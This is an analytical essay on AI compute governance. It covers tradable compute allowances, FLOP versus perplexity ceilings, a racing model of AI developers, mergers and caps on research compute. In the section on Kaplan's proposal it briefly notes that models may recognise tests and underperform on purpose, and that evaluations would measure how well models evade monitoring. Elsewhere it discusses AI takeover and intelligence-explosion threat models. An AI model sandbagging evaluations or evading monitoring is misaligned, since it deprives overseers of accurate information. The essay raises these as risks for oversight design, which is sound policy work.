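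Since every ceiling in FLOP needs constant revision, a regulator might prefer to limit what models can do. OpenAI proposed a version of this in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have 1.

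Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and said developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

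Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, thinks it amounts to no limits. That is too harsh if developers agree on thresholds, but without numbers or anyone to check compliance, it is hard to say what the proposal would prevent.

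Perplexity has a clear advantage over FLOP because it also reflects improvements in pretraining methods. A developer that found a way to train the same model with a sixth of the compute would still reach a perplexity limit. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 could therefore have allowed GPT-5.2.

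Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing" but had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

One problem is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores higher on Anthropic's index of ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a minimum for its ability but not the maximum that a ceiling needs.

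Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news site's account, explains that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A developer facing a limit in FLOP must at least use less compute or hide some of it.

The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica also mentions Anthropic's concern that developers might use the time before a limit loosened to find better training methods.

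A loss of 0.9 at OpenAI also doesn't mean the same as 0.9 at Anthropic, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. An independent body could test every model on the same secret text and measure loss per character, which would avoid differences in how companies divide text into tokens. This wouldn't help with reinforcement learning, and a company could still make its model look worse on purpose.

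Kaplan would track loss, a fully trained model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures cover more of the danger, but unlike a run's FLOP, most can't be known until the model exists. Models may also recognise the tests and do worse on purpose. A regulator could therefore keep a FLOP ceiling as a backstop and use tests during training to stop some runs earlier.

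A sixfold gain in efficiency produces a stronger model under a FLOP ceiling, but under an ability ceiling it lets the developer train the same model with a sixth of the allowances and sell the rest or use them for five more models. In the ten-unit example, the number of runs at the ceiling would then rise from five to 30 and harm from 20 to 120, the same as if the regulator had cut only the FLOP ceiling, so the regulator would still have to lower the cap.

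### What is left to trade

A strict enough ceiling can leave developers with no reason to trade. The table adds a ceiling to the earlier example of four developers with three units each, assuming that each developer does one run and has no other use for compute. Each run's harm is the square of its size.

| Ceiling | Units used by each developer | Allowance price | Combined value compared with no trade and no ceiling | Harm |
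|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 2 and 1 | $1 billion | $2.25 billion more | 50 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 2.7 and 1.3 | $0.75 billion | $1.54 billion more | 41 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 and 3 | At most $0.33 billion | The same | 36 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 and 2 | Zero | $4.87 billion less | 16 |

A ceiling of four units keeps more than two-thirds of the gain from trade and prevents nearly two-thirds of the extra harm. At three units, every developer already has as much as it may use, so nobody trades. At two, the developers can use only eight of their 12 allowances, and the price falls to zero because everyone has some to spare. The regulator has then replaced the market with ordinary regulation, and the aggregate cap has no effect.

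Real developers have many other uses for compute, so the price would probably not fall that far. Suppose the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP and five developers each completed ten runs of that size in a year. They would use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.5% of what the world's AI chips could have performed at the speed assumed earlier. Nearly all the allowances would cover experiments and inference.

One-for-one trade is fairly safe for much of that inference. It is riskier for experiments, which a single buyer could use to get ahead. A regulator could issue separate allowances for research and for serving customers, let the customer allowances trade freely, and apply the holder limit to the research allowances. Inspectors would then have to tell the two uses apart. Monitoring under the MIRI agreement would start with a similar check of whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Reinforcement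 learning makes these uses harder to distinguish, because a developer could label the attempts its model generates in training as inference for customers.

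## Could a ban on trading be the more dangerous choice?

A regulator that couldn't tell compute used for research from compute used to serve customers might ban all allowance sales. Each developer would keep its original share, and nobody could buy enough for an unusually large training run. But the ban would keep in business weak developers that might otherwise have sold their allowances and left. If developers are less careful when they have more competitors, banning trade could be more dangerous than allowing it.

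### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

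A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1, a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. If *µ* is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by skipping precautions, but if *µ* is large, ability usually decides the race.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, and all choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a competitor win. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

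*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose by being reckless.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. If the leader sets its safety at *s*, the second team can win by setting its own just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays back, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. It stays back as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 means 40%.

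The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1. Both values are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Joint projects could also reduce enmity. With five teams that each know only their own capability, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 44%.

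The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can then lower the overall risk, because weak teams take the most risk and are less likely to win against many competitors. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The results about information complicate the case for a market. A public register of allowances would tell developers roughly how much compute their competitors had. More knowledge never lowers the risk in the cases shown in the table, though it can when enmity is low and ability matters little. Any system of public compute accounts would have the same effect, with or without trade.

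### How far the model supports trade

In the model, precautions only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and its AI would certainly succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption that a team can choose complete safety, since they think no developer knows how to make such a system safe. A lone developer might also be careless because it was short of money or overconfident.

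In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the race happens once. Real developers release one system after another, and a developer in fifth place can still have a serious accident. These simplifications probably make the model understate the advantage of having fewer developers, because each additional run is another chance of disaster. But the model also lets developers choose their own level of safety. If a regulator enforced the same precautions on everyone, the number of developers would matter much less.

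Trade might not reduce the number of teams. In the example with diminishing returns, all four developers stayed in business after trading, and the leader became larger. That could still make the race safer if it widened the leader's advantage. But if the second developer bought the most, the gap would narrow and the leader would have a reason to cut corners on safety.

A more practical argument for having few developers is that regulators can inspect each one more closely. An agency with 60 inspectors could assign 30 to each of two developers but only six to each of ten. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments can oversee frontier AI because they need to watch only five to ten very large companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain also have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between six and 59 for each of the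 sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control.

Belfield would go further and consolidate frontier training in a project led by the United States and its allies, at sites with extensive security. Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous training runs, and says the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Both have since happened to some extent. So trade could reduce the number of companies with the most compute by more than it reduces the number that need inspecting.

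### When one developer wins

If a developer has no rivals, there might also be nobody able to stop it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding this. It warns that even if companies learn to make superintelligent AI safe, a tiny group or a single person could control the only such systems for some months. Some of what they could do with those systems would amount to taking over the world.

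Power could also concentrate more slowly. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a company that comes to dominate AI much as Google came to dominate search, but collects the income that workers now earn across the whole economy. The government might then join forces with the company or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government. Ordinary people would have little say in any of these cases.

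The racing model counts this harm only as the losing teams' enmity. If only one team remains and it succeeds, the model treats the result as a complete success, whatever the team does with its power. The model also makes the last mergers look the most valuable. With the same values as in the table, and each team knowing its own capability, going from ten teams to nine lowers the risk by about two percentage points, while going from two to one lowers it by 33 points, to zero.

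So the merger that removes the last competitor improves safety the most. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the remaining developer is to abuse its position, and there is no good estimate of that. A dictatorship with superintelligent AI might be permanent, whereas an accident can leave people alive to tighten the rules.

The United States already has far more AI compute than any other country. Oxford AIGI's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts its share of the global total at about 75%, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the EU. These estimates are rough, since Epoch AI's figure for Chinese companies is closer to 5%. On either figure, the United States would widen a very large lead if it bought other countries' allowances.

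### What fixed shares cost

Fixed shares limit that kind of concentration, but they don't adjust when developers' needs change. Suppose one of the four developers with three units each abandons a project and now needs only one unit. Two of the 12 units under the cap then go unused, which a regulator worried about total compute might welcome. But the chips still exist, and the leader would pay about $2 billion for a fourth unit, so both companies have a strong reason to evade the ban.

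Shares based on past use also favour developers that were already large when the deal began. Developers who expect a ban on trade have more reason to expand before the baseline year, because they won't be able to buy allowances later. A new company with safer methods might get nothing. The regulator could update the shares every few years, but if it based them on recent use, developers would run chips on worthless tasks to keep their allocation.

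If trading were banned, states whose needs had changed would press to reopen the whole deal, as Russia did over treaty limits on the tanks it could keep in its flank regions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites two agreements that didn't last. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. But neither failed because it lacked a market, and rivals would probably refuse to sell each other compute. Trade is therefore more likely to relieve pressure among allies than between the United States and China.

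A ban also removes a simple way of paying countries to join. At $1 billion per unit, a country with no frontier developer could earn $1 billion a year by selling one unit annually, which would give it a reason to support the cap. If it can't sell, its allowance is worth little, and it might make more money by staying outside the cap and hosting data centres for companies that want to avoid the limit.

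There are other ways to compensate countries for taking part. Belfield would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they had an approved system of regulation. The AI Futures Project would offer them data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The regulator could also buy their allowances and cancel them, which would pay these countries without giving any developer more compute. Astral Codex Ten considers wider participation a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because only the United States and China can do much with AI. But Oxford AIGI argues that mid-sized democracies could feasibly build frontier models together. If so, a deal that ignored them could leave out a future competitor.

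### Sales by another name

A ban on trading can cause more harm than free trade if it doesn't cover mergers, because a developer that can't buy allowances can buy the company that holds them. In the four-developer example, where the harm from a run was the square of its size, free trade raised total harm from 36 to 50. Suppose the regulator bans sales of allowances, but the leader buys the smallest developer. The smallest developer's three units are worth about $4.2 billion to the leader and only $1.1 billion to the smallest developer. After the merger, the three remaining companies have six, three and three units, and total harm is 54.

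Companies in the industry often merge or buy one another. Tomás Aguirre (2024; not the Anthony Aguirre who proposed a limit on training runs) surveyed 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain in May 2024 and found about 80 significant mergers and acquisitions. The regulator could let a merged company keep only the larger of the two allocations and redistribute the other. That would remove the incentive to merge for extra allowances, but it would also make it harder to rescue a failing developer.

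Some deals have much the same effect as a formal merger. In a submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, the campaign group OMI argues that partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers act as de facto mergers. It makes a similar complaint about "acqui-hires", in which a company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. What remains of the start-up could then use its allowances to run jobs for its former employees.

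Leasing is simpler still, because if the allowance belongs to whoever owns the chips, a small developer can keep its allowances and rent its data centre to the leader, as SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic. Assigning allowances to the user prevents this but creates another loophole. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could do its research with another company's publicly available models. The work would run on the second company's chips, and that company's records would show an ordinary customer.

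Governments can order developers to combine. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated that such a project could bring forward the growth of compute by two years. The project would not require any sale of allowances, so a ban on trading would need to limit joint projects too. But the government enforcing the ban may itself want such a project.

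### Limiting the share spent on research

Several current plans try to slow AI without a market, mostly by controlling what each company does with its own compute. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out the AI Futures Project's options in *How to pace the US frontier*. They wrote the options in about a week and call them tentative.

The simplest option is to temporarily pause improvements to frontier models, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Another option is to set minimum shares, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, with limited exceptions, which leaves 5% for everything else. Auditors needn't judge whether each published project really concerns safety, because a company has little reason to give useful discoveries to its competitors.

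With minimum shares, no company can use most of its compute for secret research, however many chips it has. But the company with the most chips can still do the most research. Five per cent of a million H100s is 50,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. Two developers could also sell each other AI services for research and count them as work for outside customers, so auditors would have to check who the customers were.

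As an alternative to minimum shares, Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This would slow the feedback from each model to the next. A company with more compute could still run more copies of an old model as AI researchers than its competitors, but it wouldn't get earlier access to a new one.

In the long run, they prefer a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Like risk weights, this limit would treat careful and careless developers differently and would depend on the same uncertain judgements. The number of developers would also matter. If five companies each independently ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 45%.

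In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of its compute that each company can use to make AI more capable. Companies would log and classify their work and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

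The cap covers experiments as well as final training runs, so it avoids a problem with per-run ceilings. Lifland warns that if governments only delay training runs, developers keep finding better methods in the meantime. They could then make a sudden leap once they were allowed to train again, or a rival could steal the methods.

But limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to research doesn't limit the total amount. Under a 15% cap, Anthropic could have used about 180,000 of the H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 for research, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 16 days. A company can raise its research limit by acquiring more chips or merging with a competitor. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would regain its original amount of research compute after about a year. A cap on total research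 compute would prevent this, but the regulator would again have to decide how much each company gets.

Checking compliance would be difficult too. In a fuller version of the plan with the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) worry most about tricks such as using outside compute and misclassifying research. They think stronger auditing could limit errors to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for capabilities research could really be using 21%.

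The think tank IFP proposes that, if automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk, policymakers should encourage companies to move compute and staff from that research to wider use of AI or to safety work. This would spare companies from slowing down too early, but someone would have to recognise the threshold in time.

### Dozens of companies at the frontier

Larsen and Dean see Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, as one policy that could follow their cap. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies must publish all their AI research, and the two governments raise a shared ceiling on capabilities over time. Dozens of companies around the world can catch up. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's forecast is that in 2035 about ten companies, across three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter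 of the leader's compute.

This plan is almost the opposite of the consolidation that Armstrong and colleagues recommend. It does more than the other plans to keep one company from gaining unmatched power, and open research would prevent a large buyer of compute from pulling ahead through secret discoveries. The plan relies on the ceiling, rather than each company's own caution, to keep the race safe. If the ceiling failed, many closely matched developers would be racing while knowing a great deal about one another, which is close to the most dangerous arrangement in the racing model.

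Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a similar criticism. World compute would keep growing under the deal, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, or a day if it broke down in 2040. More companies and countries would also be able to start one.

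As a final safeguard, the deal would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could threaten to destroy the other's if it cheated. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, partly because of how the plan divides compute. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of the active compute and China 20%. Each country would also keep some chips in protected storage, in proportion to its share of compute before the deal, which was 80% for the United States and 8% for China. Destroying the active data centres would therefore reduce China from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it, which gives China a reason not to punish an American violation.

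Another objection, raised in the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the plan explains in detail how governments would watch every use of compute but has almost no procedure for deciding which uses to allow. Without one, governments would have to negotiate some decisions that a market would settle by price, and every important decision could reopen the deal.

Plan A does leave room for cap-and-trade in ordinary phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could secretly link that many today. If output of these devices were on course to double, governments might limit it with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI, or both. One-for-one trading suits these devices better than it suits data centres, because billions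 of people own them and it hardly matters which factory makes the next laptop.
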